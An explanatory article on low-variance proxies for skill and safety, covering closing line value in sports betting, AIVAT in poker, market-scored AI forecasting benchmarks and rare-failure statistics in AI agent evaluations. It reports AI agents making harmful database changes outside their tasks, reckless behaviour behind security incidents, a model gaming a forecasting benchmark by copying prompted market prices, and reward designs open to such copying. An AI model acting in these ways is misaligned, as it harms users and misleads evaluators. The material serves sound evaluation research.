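# Low-variance proxies for skill and safety when outcomes are rare and noisy

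## Why rare and noisy outcomes say little about skill

A low-variance proxy is a measurement that people use in place of the outcome they care about, because the proxy is steadier, comes earlier or arrives more often. As a proxy for profit, sports bettors compare the price they took with the last price the market offered. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers score the separate steps of a solution in place of the final answer, and safety engineers count near misses as a stand-in for serious failures in use. People use proxies when the outcome is so rare, or depends so much on luck, that even an honest record of it is weak evidence.

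At decimal odds of 1.91, which are common when two sides are evenly matched, a winning one-unit bet returns 1.91 units including the stake, so a bettor must win about 52.4% of bets to break even. Someone who places 100 such bets a month by tossing a coin loses 4.5% of all stakes in the long run, yet still profits in about 31% of months, since 53 wins are enough. A good bettor who wins 54% of bets earns about 3% of stakes in the long run and profits in about 62% of months. Skill therefore only doubles the chance of a profitable month. If one bettor in twenty is that good and the rest toss coins, the coin-tossers account for about nine in ten profitable months.

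A clean safety record can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw kinds of unwanted behaviour that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access. A test can miss a failure because it is too short to catch a rare event, or because its conditions differ from those of real use. OpenAI's account points mainly to the difference in conditions, since the tests suited models that worked for shorter stretches.

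Variance is how much an estimate differs by chance from sample to sample, and a longer test reduces it. Bias is the error that remains no matter how much data of the same kind we collect.

### The square-root law

The usual measure of chance error is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the value it would settle on with unlimited data. Suppose we average n independent results, each with standard deviation σ, the typical distance of a single result from the long-run average. Variances of independent results add up, so the sum of the n results has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error is the square root of that, σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much.

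Each bet wins 0.91 units or loses 1, so the standard deviation is about 0.95. After 100 bets, the standard error of the average return is about 9.5% of stakes, three times the good bettor's edge. Reducing this error to half the edge takes about 3,700 bets, or three years at the same pace, and the bettor's methods and the market may both change in that time.

Scores on tests of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a file editor or a web browser, also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies between runs. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that automated tests grade as solved or unsolved. Each combination of three models, two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two randomness settings attempted the full set ten times, for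 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One configuration of Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% and ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Scores varied even at the setting that should in theory make a model's output repeatable, partly because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points from a single run, and a gain of that size may be due to chance.

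*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports calculations by the same group showing that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. As the formula predicts, halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

Newer models can score more consistently from run to run, but that removes only part of the uncertainty in their scores. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 computer-operation tasks five times and averaged 90.82%, with a standard deviation of 1.79 points between runs. It earned full credit on 42 tasks in every run and never earned full credit on six. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If the 50 tasks were a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error for the whole pool could be as much as 4 points, and rerunning the same tasks would not remove it.

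Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how treating repeated runs of the same task as independent understates the uncertainty in an average score. The variance of that average has two parts. One comes from differences between tasks and shrinks only with the number of tasks, while the other comes from luck within each task and shrinks with the total number of runs. In their simulated example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, treating all 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, whereas the correct figure is 7.3.

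Adding more tasks also has a limit. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how reliably agent leaderboards rank the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a leaderboard included only a few scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10, because some models happen to suit some scaffolds. An evaluator who can add only tasks can't average out that error, so it acts like a bias.

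### Rare failures and the rule of three

The rarer failures are, the more trials it takes to estimate their rate to a given relative precision. If each trial fails with probability p, the standard error of the failure rate observed over n trials is √(p(1−p)/n). For small p, the standard error as a fraction of p is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Relative precision therefore depends on the number of failures, however many trials it takes to observe them. Estimating a rate of one in a thousand to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, which means around 100,000 trials.

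Rare failures also make it hard to compare good systems. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic reliability, GPT-6.2 Astra answered wrongly in 2.24% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 2.73%. Each model would need to answer about 8,000 independent questions for a gap of that size to reach twice its standard error.

When an evaluator observes no failures, the formula gives an estimated standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn against interpreting this as certainty about the failure rate. The standard remedy is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure.

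If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n because ln 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

Zero failures in 1,000 trials is thus still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a system used a million times could fail 3,000 times.

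Surgeons had been seeing claims of zero mortality when Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) introduced them to the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

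The bound is a worst case compatible with the data, and it can lie far above the most likely rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But doctors already knew that the old dye caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and an analysis that starts by assuming the new dye is probably similar gives an expected rate of 0.022%. In drug regulation, the rule can also overstate the frequency of a side effect that no trial observed, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The lower estimate, however, depends on the assumption that the new dye resembles the old one. A similar assumption is harder to justify when a chatbot's record is used to estimate the risk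 of a model that works unattended for days, because the two systems are less alike than the two dyes.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean test, one with no harmful responses, should change an evaluator's mind. The ratio compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. About 300 harmless responses are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the usual 95% standard, but distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.05% is harder. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower. An evaluator who began at even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 43%. Kaur concludes that present benchmarks are adequate for common harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

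The trials also have to repeat the same task with the same model, because a single run can miss damage that happens only sometimes. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) ran nine models as agents in a simulated company database, for a total of 2,128 runs, and checked the database afterwards for harmful changes outside the task. No combination of model and task in the confirmatory data caused damage on every run. Among thirteen combinations that sometimes caused damage, a single run was clean 80% of the time. The figure was 57.5% in a smaller set of five, which Khurdi considers too little data to confirm the first result. The most capable model caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. An auditor would need about 18 runs of that task for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

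### Two families of remedy

When more data can't be collected, some methods keep the outcome as the measure and subtract luck from it. A poker player who receives unusually good cards will win more than their skill alone would explain, and an analyst who knows what such cards are worth on average can subtract the excess. Statisticians call the correcting quantity a control variate. Because its average is known in advance, the correction reduces scatter without adding bias. The method requires luck that someone can observe and whose effect they can estimate, and it helps little with a failure that has never occurred.

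The other family replaces the outcome with a different measure. Examples include scores for reasoning steps, counts of near misses, and closing line value, which compares the bettor's odds with the market's final odds. A proxy that replaces the outcome altogether, with nothing to correct its bias, is a surrogate. Mild failures are an obvious candidate because they are more common than serious ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that its earlier published assessments had included milder forms of the reckless behaviour behind several real security incidents. Those assessments had not shown behaviour as serious as what followed.

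A proxy is more accurate than the outcome record if its lower variance outweighs its bias. The average squared error of an estimate equals its variance plus the square of its bias. Suppose a proxy for the bettor's return has a standard error of 1 percentage point after 100 bets and runs 2 points too high. Its typical error is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points, against 9.5 for the profit record, so the proxy is much more accurate despite its bias. After 10,000 bets, the profit record has a standard error of just under 1 point, while the proxy is still 2 points off. The two are equally accurate at about 2,200 bets, and a bettor's record can eventually grow past that number. For failures that occur once in a million uses, the equivalent point may require more testing than a developer could do, in which case nobody can learn the size of the proxy's bias from the outcomes.

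### Measuring and rewarding

All of this assumes that people and systems behave the same whether or not they are measured. That assumption weakens once pay, publication or training depends on the measurement.

Selecting the best of several runs can inflate a noisy score. A developer who ran the Qwen3-32B agent ten times and published the best result would report 26.4% instead of 23.9%, a gain of 2.5 points without changing the agent. Rewarding noisy scores therefore partly rewards developers for trying often and keeping the luckiest result. A lower-variance proxy reduces this problem, which is one reason to prefer it to a noisy outcome even when rewards are at stake.

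Bias becomes more dangerous, however, when a proxy is rewarded. A proxy follows an outcome because both depend on an underlying quality, such as skill or care, but there are usually ways to raise the proxy without changing that quality. An observer who only measures may never encounter them, but a person with a bonus to earn will look for them, and a training process strengthens whatever raises the score. Kaur borrows from medicine the condition that a proxy supports claims about the real endpoint only if it predicts that endpoint in the population the claim is about. People or models that have adapted to a reward are a different population from the one in which the correlation was first checked.

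Rewarding a proxy can still work. After the failures in internal use, OpenAI built tests from the incidents, used them to improve the model, and reported safer behaviour once the model was back in service, though it didn't publish the size of the effect. The tests probably stayed close to the outcome because they came from real failures. Anyone who rewards a proxy has to check afterwards that it still tracks the outcome, which is hard because the outcome is still rare.

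## Beating the closing line in sports betting

Sports betting is a good place to check whether a proxy tracks its outcome. Each result is mostly luck, but researchers can compare hundreds of thousands of prices with what happened. The proxy is closing line value (CLV), which compares the price a bettor took with the closing line, the last price the market offers before the event starts. Some professional bettors trust CLV more than their own profits as a measure of skill.

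### Odds, margins and moving prices

Decimal odds are fair when they equal one divided by the probability of winning, because bettor and bookmaker then both break even in the long run. A team with a 50% chance has fair odds of 2.00. A bettor who picks teams by coin toss at odds of 1.91 loses 4.5% of stakes on average, and this is the bookmaker's margin. It can be calculated from the odds alone. If both teams are at 1.91, their implied probabilities (one divided by the odds) add up to 104.7%, and the margin is 1 − 1/1.047, or 4.5%.

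*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) puts bookmaker margins at about 2.5% for Pinnacle, which accepts large bets from skilled customers, and about 4.5% for the other bookmakers in its data.

Bookmakers usually publish an opening price a few days before a game and change it as news and money come in (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022, *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*). A bet keeps the price at which it was made. If a few bettors learn early that a team's best player is injured, they bet on the opponent, and the bookmaker lowers the opponent's odds until the bet no longer looks profitable to those bettors. The closing price comes after all such bets and all the public news, so it should be the most accurate.

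This argument depends on informed people being able to bet enough to move the price and on the bookmaker wanting an accurate price, and neither is certain. A bookmaker who aims for equal stakes on both sides ends up with a price that reflects what bettors expect, which may differ from what will happen. Vandenbruaene and colleagues also cite evidence that bookmakers set slightly biased lines on purpose, since they earn more when most of the money is on the losing side.

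### The arithmetic of one bet

The formula for CLV is:

CLV = odds taken / closing odds − 1

Suppose that three days before a game a bookmaker offers 2.05 on the home team and 1.79 on the visitors. A bettor takes the 2.05. By the start, the odds on both teams are 1.91, so the bettor's closing line value (CLV) is 2.05/1.91 − 1, or 7.3%.

The closing odds include the margin, so the 7.3% figure overstates the bettor's expected profit. Both teams closed at the same price, which implies a 50% chance for each and fair closing odds of 2.00. Measured against those fair odds, CLV is 2.05/2.00 − 1, or 2.5%. If the closing line is right, the bettor wins half the time and collects 2.05 times the stake, so the expected profit is 0.5 × 2.05 − 1, also 2.5%.

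The same reasoning works for any bet if the margin falls equally on both sides. With a margin m and a true winning probability p, the closing odds are (1 − m)/p. A bet at other odds returns p times those odds, minus one, on average. Substituting for p gives:

expected return = (1 + CLV)(1 − m) − 1

At a 4.5% margin, a bettor needs a CLV of about 4.7% to break even. If the bettor in the example had taken odds of 1.95, the CLV would have been 2.1% and the expected return −2.5%. A bettor can therefore beat the closing line on every bet and still lose money steadily. At a 2.5% margin, the break-even CLV is about 2.6%, which is one reason skilled bettors prefer bookmakers with low margins.

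### Why 25 bets might replace 10,000

A bettor with a 2% edge at even money (odds of 2.00) wins 51% of bets. Each bet gains or loses one unit, so the standard deviation is close to 1. By the square-root law, it takes (2 × 1/0.02)² = 10,000 bets for the edge to be two standard errors above zero.

Suppose the same bettor's fair-price CLV also averages 2%, with a standard deviation of 5% from bet to bet. The number of bets needed falls to (2 × 0.05/0.02)², or 25. CLV varies less than returns do because it doesn't depend on the result of the game. An even-money bet returns plus or minus 100%, whereas prices typically move by a few per cent. The standard deviation is 20 times smaller, so the sample can be 400 times smaller.

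The answer is sensitive to the assumed 5%. In *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*, an article for a company that sells betting alerts, Buchdahl suggests a figure nearer 10%. That would raise the requirement to 100 bets, still a small fraction of 10,000.

The calculation also treats the 25 bets as independent. That is reasonable for results, since one game's score rarely affects another's, but price movements often have a common cause. A bettor may place three bets on one game that all gain from the same injury report, or may always back underdogs during a month when the public favours them too. If bets come in groups of five, and CLVs within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is three times as large (1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3), so the bettor needs 75 bets instead of 25. If one shift in opinion affects a whole season, more bets from that season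 add little information.

Even 25 independent bets would show only that the bettor beats the closing line. If that line overstates the chances of the teams the bettor likes by enough to account for the 2% margin, the bettor has no real edge. Measuring closing line value (CLV) on more bets would not reveal the error, because CLV compares the bettor's odds with the closing line rather than with the results of games.

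### How accurate closing prices are

The largest test comes from Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*. They collected closing odds from up to 32 bookmakers for 479,440 football matches in 818 leagues. They averaged the odds for each possible result, converted the average to a probability, and sorted the probabilities into narrow bands. They then compared the probabilities in each band with how often those results occurred. A straight line explained at least 99.5% of the variation between bands for home wins, draws and away wins. The implied probabilities were about 3 to 6 percentage points too high, which is roughly what a bookmaker's margin would produce.

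The closing line agrees impressively well with results on average, but overestimates in some matches can offset underestimates in others within the same band of odds. A bettor doesn't choose matches at random, so the line could still be wrong about the ones that this bettor picks.

There is also good evidence that prices become more accurate before the start, at least in some markets. In *Informed Traders and Price Variations in the Betting Market*, Gandar, Dare and colleagues (1998) studied point spreads in the National Basketball Association (NBA). A point spread is the number of points by which the favourite must win for a bet on it to pay out. Closing spreads were significantly better forecasts than opening spreads. The changes between the two were proportional to the biases in the opening spreads and large enough to remove them.

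In American football, *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no significant difference in accuracy between opening and closing lines, but the line moved by two points or more in only about 10% of the games in its data, so there was little difference to detect. Alpha Architect's *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC* (2013) summarises an analysis of the 1972 season, in which lines became more informative during the week but still mispriced four prestigious teams and gave too much weight to the previous week's results. One season is a small sample, but more betting by the public would not necessarily fix mistakes of this kind.

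Two studies of more recent markets give stronger reasons to doubt the closing line. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* followed prices at four bookmakers for 3,681 baseball games. For weekend day games, closing prices were significantly worse forecasts than prices 90 minutes earlier. Lines also tended to overreact, then move partway back.

In *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, Moskowitz analysed more than 100,000 betting contracts in four American sports over almost three decades. Between opening and close, prices moved partly in line with teams' past performance, as bettors chased recent winners. The results of the games completely reversed these moves. Moskowitz found the effect too small to exploit after costs, but it means that closing line value (CLV) can reflect skill at predicting other bettors rather than games. Someone who backs teams on winning runs before other bettors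 do will gain CLV as the price moves, but gain nothing when the game ends.

Errors in closing prices generally appear to be smaller than the bookmaker's margin. Vandenbruaene and colleagues reviewed 628 simple strategies for betting on point spreads and found none that was significantly profitable after correcting for the number of strategies tested. Such small errors can still make CLV unreliable, because an error of 2%, though too small to exploit at a 4.5% margin, is as large as the edge that the 25 bets were supposed to detect.

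### Whelan's test

In *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, the economist Karl Whelan tested how well CLV predicts profit. He collected odds on the winner of 3,670 NBA games over three seasons, at six times from a day to ten minutes before the start. He chose this market partly because its prices show no bias against long shots. For the closing line, he used the median of the final quotes from a range of American bookmakers. He calculated the CLV of every quote, sorted the quotes into ten equal groups from worst to best, and calculated what betting on each group would have earned.

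About half of the quotes had positive CLV, and they did better than the rest. Yet three of the five groups with positive CLV made no profit. The best group returned 11.4%, but the second-best, with an average CLV of 5%, returned only 0.2%.

The formula predicts the second-best group's result well. With a 4.5% margin, the expected return is 1.05 × 0.955 − 1, or about 0.3%. The data are too noisy to guarantee such close agreement, because all quotes on the same team in the same game win or lose together. The group's quotes come from at most 3,670 games, which suggests a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points or more for bets near even money, so a return of 2% or −1% would also have been unsurprising. Still, returns rise with CLV and break even at a CLV of around 5%, as the formula implies.

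Whelan's data are therefore consistent with CLV as a measure of how good a price was, but they refute the claim, common in betting advice, that any positive CLV means profit. Whelan quotes a well-known professional bettor, Spanky, who has said that beating the closing line guarantees long-term success. On a 2021 podcast, Spanky added that bettors have to beat it by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin. With that condition, he and Whelan hardly disagree about the arithmetic.

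They may still disagree about individual bettors. Whelan argues that someone who bets early to get CLV will probably get as many bad prices as good ones and so lose the usual 4.5%. Among quotes taken a day before the game, the best group returned 16% and the worst lost 25%. His argument seems right for someone with no special ability. But he sorted quotes rather than bettors, and he could do so only after the closing prices were available. His test therefore can't show whether some people repeatedly find quotes from the top groups, or whether those people go on to profit. Testing that would require following individual bettors and checking whether CLV in their first few hundred bets predicts returns in later ones. Whelan accepts that it may be a sign of skill when the market consistently moves in someone's favour.

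His method also combines two ways of getting a good price. A quote can beat the median closing price because the whole market moved later, or because one bookmaker was offering more than the others at the time. A bettor can spot the second kind by comparing bookmakers' prices, without having any opinion about basketball.

### High CLV without skill

The quality of the closing line depends on who can bet and when. Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, studied 20 years of Japanese horse racing, where the winners share a pool of stakes after the organiser takes 20%. Everyone receives the final odds, whenever they bet, so CLV in the usual sense doesn't exist there. Almost half the money arrives in the last five minutes, since informed bettors have a reason to wait. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had fallen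 in the last five minutes gave bettors higher returns, by roughly 3.5 percentage points for a 10% fall on a typical horse. The last bets evidently carried information that the final odds did not fully reflect.

Even a respected closing line may become less reliable over time. *A view from the Pinnacle*, an independent analysis of European football, used Pinnacle's closing odds, with the margin removed, to find bets at other bookmakers that should have been profitable. From the 2023/24 season onwards, 6,806 such bets returned 1.9% when the odds implied 4.2%. One suggested cause is arbitrage, in which people lock in a profit by betting on opposite results at different bookmakers and push Pinnacle's price away from the best estimate. The shortfall could also be due to chance, because the standard error is at least about 1.2 percentage points and the analyst chose the starting season after seeing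 where returns had dropped. The shortfall is a reason to keep checking the closing line against results, but it doesn't prove that the line has failed.

The formula can overstate returns on long shots because it assumes that the margin falls equally on both sides of a bet, while bookmakers and betting pools often take more from bets on unlikely winners. In the Japanese races, Hanyu and colleagues found that the expected return on a 100-yen bet fell by 0.14 yen for each one-unit increase in the final odds. By that estimate, a bet on a horse at odds of 55 is expected to return 7 yen less than a bet on a horse at odds of 5. In American college basketball, according to Whelan, the easiest way to gain CLV is to bet early on teams with little chance of winning. But the closing odds on those teams are so poor that even bettors with a large CLV lose money. If the real margin on such a team were 15%,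 a bettor with a CLV of 10% would lose 6.5% of stakes.

The bias can also run the other way. In *Do Sportsbooks Accurately Price Money Line Odds?*, Krieger and Shank (2026) calculated the results of staking $110 on every National Football League game. Backing every favourite to win lost an average of $4.53 a game, while backing every underdog lost less than one cent. A bettor on those underdogs would have needed almost no CLV to make a profit. A single break-even figure for all bets is therefore misleading, and anyone comparing two bettors by CLV should check whether they bet on similar kinds of team.

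Bettors can also move the closing line themselves. Suppose a market attracts little money, and someone with no information places a large bet at 1.91 on a team with a 50% chance of winning. The bookmaker cuts the odds to 1.82 in response, and nobody bets enough on the other side to bring them back. The bettor's CLV is 4.9%, but the expected return is still −4.5%, because the team's chance of winning has not changed. A tipster with many followers can move the price without staking anything, because the followers bet on the published pick. If people pay for tips because of a tipster's CLV, tipsters with large audiences can earn more without making better picks.

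Copying is harder to judge, because it can be profitable. When a leading bookmaker changes its price, slower ones may take a while to follow, and a quick customer can bet at the old odds. Kaunitz and colleagues tested a related strategy in which they made no forecasts of their own and bet whenever one bookmaker's odds were far enough above the average of all bookmakers. In a simulation with ten years of closing odds, 56,435 bets returned 3.5%, while randomly selected bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%. The strategy also made money over five months of real betting, but some bookmakers began to limit the researchers' accounts severely within weeks of the first bets.

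For a bettor who copies in this way, CLV is a fair guide to profit for as long as bookmakers accept the bets. It is a poor guide to whether the bettor can predict games, because their information comes from the market and they depend on other people continuing to forecast. A bettor with an original method may show no CLV at first because, as Buchdahl points out, the closing price won't reflect what they know if bookmakers don't yet recognise them as skilled. An employer who hired analysts on CLV alone could therefore prefer the copier to the bettor with the original method.

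### Scoring AI forecasters against market prices

Developers of AI forecasting systems face the same problem as bettors but wait longer for results, since a question about an election or a war may take months or years to resolve. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, provide a price in the meantime. A contract that pays one dollar and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

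*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses such prices to score AI models' forecasts before the outcomes are known. It regularly collects the models' probabilities for future events, and some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench replaces o with the previous day's crowd forecast, which is either a market price or a website's combined human forecast. Once the question resolves, the benchmark rescores the forecast against the actual result.

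A model that copies the market price would get a perfect interim score of zero if the price didn't change. If it copied a price of 60% that later rose to 70%, it would score 0.01. When a model left a market question blank, the 2024 rules gave it the market price as its forecast, so that other models wouldn't gain an advantage by collecting prices from the websites.

The interim score removes the luck of the final result, but it can penalise a forecaster for knowing more than the market. Suppose the market price stays at 60% when the true probability is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% gets an interim score of 0.01, while one who copies the market gets zero, and lower scores are better. Once many such questions resolve, the ranking reverses, with the better forecaster averaging 0.21 and the copier 0.22. Karger and colleagues defend the interim score on the grounds that crowd forecasts tend to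 approach the truth as resolution approaches, which is also bettors' argument for the closing line. The argument is strongest just before resolution, when there is the least time left to wait for the result.

The benchmark *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) scores an AI system by subtracting its Brier score on resolved questions from the market's. It uses the market price at the deadline for submitting forecasts, so a system that repeats that price scores exactly zero, and only a system that improves on it can expect a positive score. Even with this baseline, detecting an average advantage of 0.02 with 80% probability takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes four times as many. An advantage of 0.02 is already large, since a forecaster who knew every true probability would have it only if market prices were typically wrong by about 14 percentage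 points.

ForecastBench later adopted a similar adjustment, partly to compare models that had answered different questions. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that GPT-4.5 led all AI models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. The benchmark had included market prices in the prompts, and GPT-4.5 was largely repeating them. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly.

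ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect forecasts score 100, and a constant 50% scores 50. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that under ForecastBench's newer rules, a model that copied the price in its prompt would have scored 70.9 on market questions as of 11 August 2026. That price was ten days old by the deadline, and a model that looked up the current one would have scored 72.3.

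Of 527 sets of forecasts with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, they would have done better by submitting it unchanged.

The two entries that came closest to showing an advantage over the market were a system from Cassi AI, at 76.6, and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), at 75.6. Each was significantly better than the market when Dominus tested it alone, which is a fair test because other people had already singled out both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had announced in July 2026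 that Cassi's system was ahead of the superforecasters on market questions. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the leading systems might only be repackaging market prices. Copying alone can't explain Cassi's score, since it is higher than either price would earn. The system may still start from the price and adjust it, and the score can't distinguish this from an independent forecast that happens to be close to the market.

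The published index can also change when nobody's forecasts do, because it depends on how hard the whole pool of questions has been. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, yet their score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Their measured advantage over the market stayed the same, and that advantage is a better guide than the index to whether a forecaster adds anything.

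Some developers also use market prices in training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats them as the best available estimate of the true probabilities when it doesn't use real results. This gives a model feedback sooner, and the feedback doesn't depend on the luck of a single result. But if the reward depends only on how close a forecast is to the price, a model can earn the maximum by copying the price, and it loses reward whenever it correctly disagrees with the market.

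## Subtracting luck without changing the average

Closing line value avoids luck by leaving out the result of the game, while a control variate keeps the result and subtracts the luck an evaluator can observe.

### How a control variate works

Let Y be the outcome, such as a poker player's winnings on one hand, and let X be a measure of luck, such as a score for the cards the player received. The expectation of X, written E[X], is its long-run average, which anyone can work out from the composition of the deck. The evaluator replaces Y with

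Y′ = Y − β(X − E[X])

where β is a constant fixed in advance. The term in brackets averages zero, so Y′ has the same average as Y whatever the value of β.

The variance does depend on β:

Var(Y′) = Var(Y) − 2β Cov(X, Y) + β² Var(X)

Cov(X, Y) is the covariance, which is positive when good cards and good results tend to come together. As β varies, the variance traces a U-shaped curve, and setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point at β = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Substituting that value leaves Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)²/Var(X). Since the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, this simplifies to

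Var(Y′) = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y)

Suppose a player's winnings have a standard deviation of 10 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). The card score has a standard deviation of 6 points and a correlation of 0.9 with winnings. The best β is 0.9 × 10/6, or 1.5. The evaluator therefore subtracts 6 big blinds from the result when the cards score 4 points above average and adds 6 when they score 4 points below. The adjustment leaves 1 − 0.81, or 19%, of the variance, so 1,900 adjusted hands are as informative as 10,000 raw ones.

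The reduction in variance shrinks quickly as the correlation weakens, and a correlation of 0.5 still leaves 75% of the variance. The average stays correct whatever the value of β, but a badly chosen β can increase the variance. At twice the best value, the variance is the same as with no adjustment, and beyond that it is higher.

### Correcting poker results with AIVAT

In 2015, four professional poker players played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet up to their whole stack. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem with the action-informed value assessment tool, which applies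 a series of small control variates to every hand.

AIVAT needs a value function, a program that estimates how much a player can expect to win from a given position. After each chance event, such as the dealer turning over a card, AIVAT adds a correction to the player's result. The correction is the average value over all the cards that could have come, minus the value after the card that did.

Suppose one card in four would help the player. The value function puts the position at +8 big blinds after a helpful card and at −2 after any other, so the average is 0.5. The correction is −7.5 after a helpful card and +2.5 otherwise. The probability-weighted average of the corrections is 0.25 × (−7.5) + 0.75 × 2.5 = 0.

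Now suppose the value function is badly wrong and puts the position at −4 after a helpful card and +4 after any other. The average is 2, and the corrections are +6 and −2, which still average zero. This evaluator adds to the winnings of players who were already lucky, so the scatter grows, but the errors cancel in the long run. A poor value function therefore reduces precision without adding bias, as long as the probabilities are right.

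AIVAT also treats some of the players' decisions as luck. Good poker players act partly at random so that opponents can't infer their cards from their bets. A program that bluffs one time in ten with a certain hand may happen to bluff when its opponent has a weak hand, which is luck. If the evaluator knows the program's probabilities, AIVAT can correct for the choice as it does for a card. It doesn't correct for a human opponent's choices, because nobody knows their probabilities. It also averages the result over all the private cards the program could have held while betting as it did, since the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way.

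Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands between two copies of a weak program. The standard deviation fell from 25.96 chips a hand to 8.10. This cut the variance by about 90%, so the same precision takes a tenth as many hands. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by only 18%. They got these results with a crude value function that did not distinguish between most card situations.

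A better value function helps a great deal. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, a little over four standard errors above zero. With AIVAT, using the program's own value function, the estimate was 48.6, more than 20 standard errors above zero. The standard deviation fell by 85%, which gives the same precision as playing about 44 times as many hands.

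The correction can also reverse the apparent result. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against their company's poker program, which plays far better than the models do. Before correction, GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over the private cards the program could have held reduces this to 5.52. Correcting for the cards dealt subtracts another 9.59, and correcting for the program's random choices subtracts 13.77, leaving a loss of 17.84. Claude Opus 4.6 went from a win of 20.94 to a loss of 20.35. Both corrected figures are more than four standard errors below zero. GPT-5.4's hands cost $1,915, and the paper estimates that the same precision without AIVAT would take ten times as many hands.

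Removing luck doesn't change what the average measures. As Provost and colleagues note, their program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so even with more hands, the benchmark would miss a kind of weakness that a cleverer opponent would exploit, such as betting too predictably.

### Who can manipulate the correction

A tipster with many followers can raise their closing line value without picking better teams. Burch and colleagues point out that players can't raise their expected AIVAT score by changing their play to suit the method, because the corrections average zero however they play. It is therefore much safer to reward people for a score corrected with a control variate than for a surrogate like closing line value.

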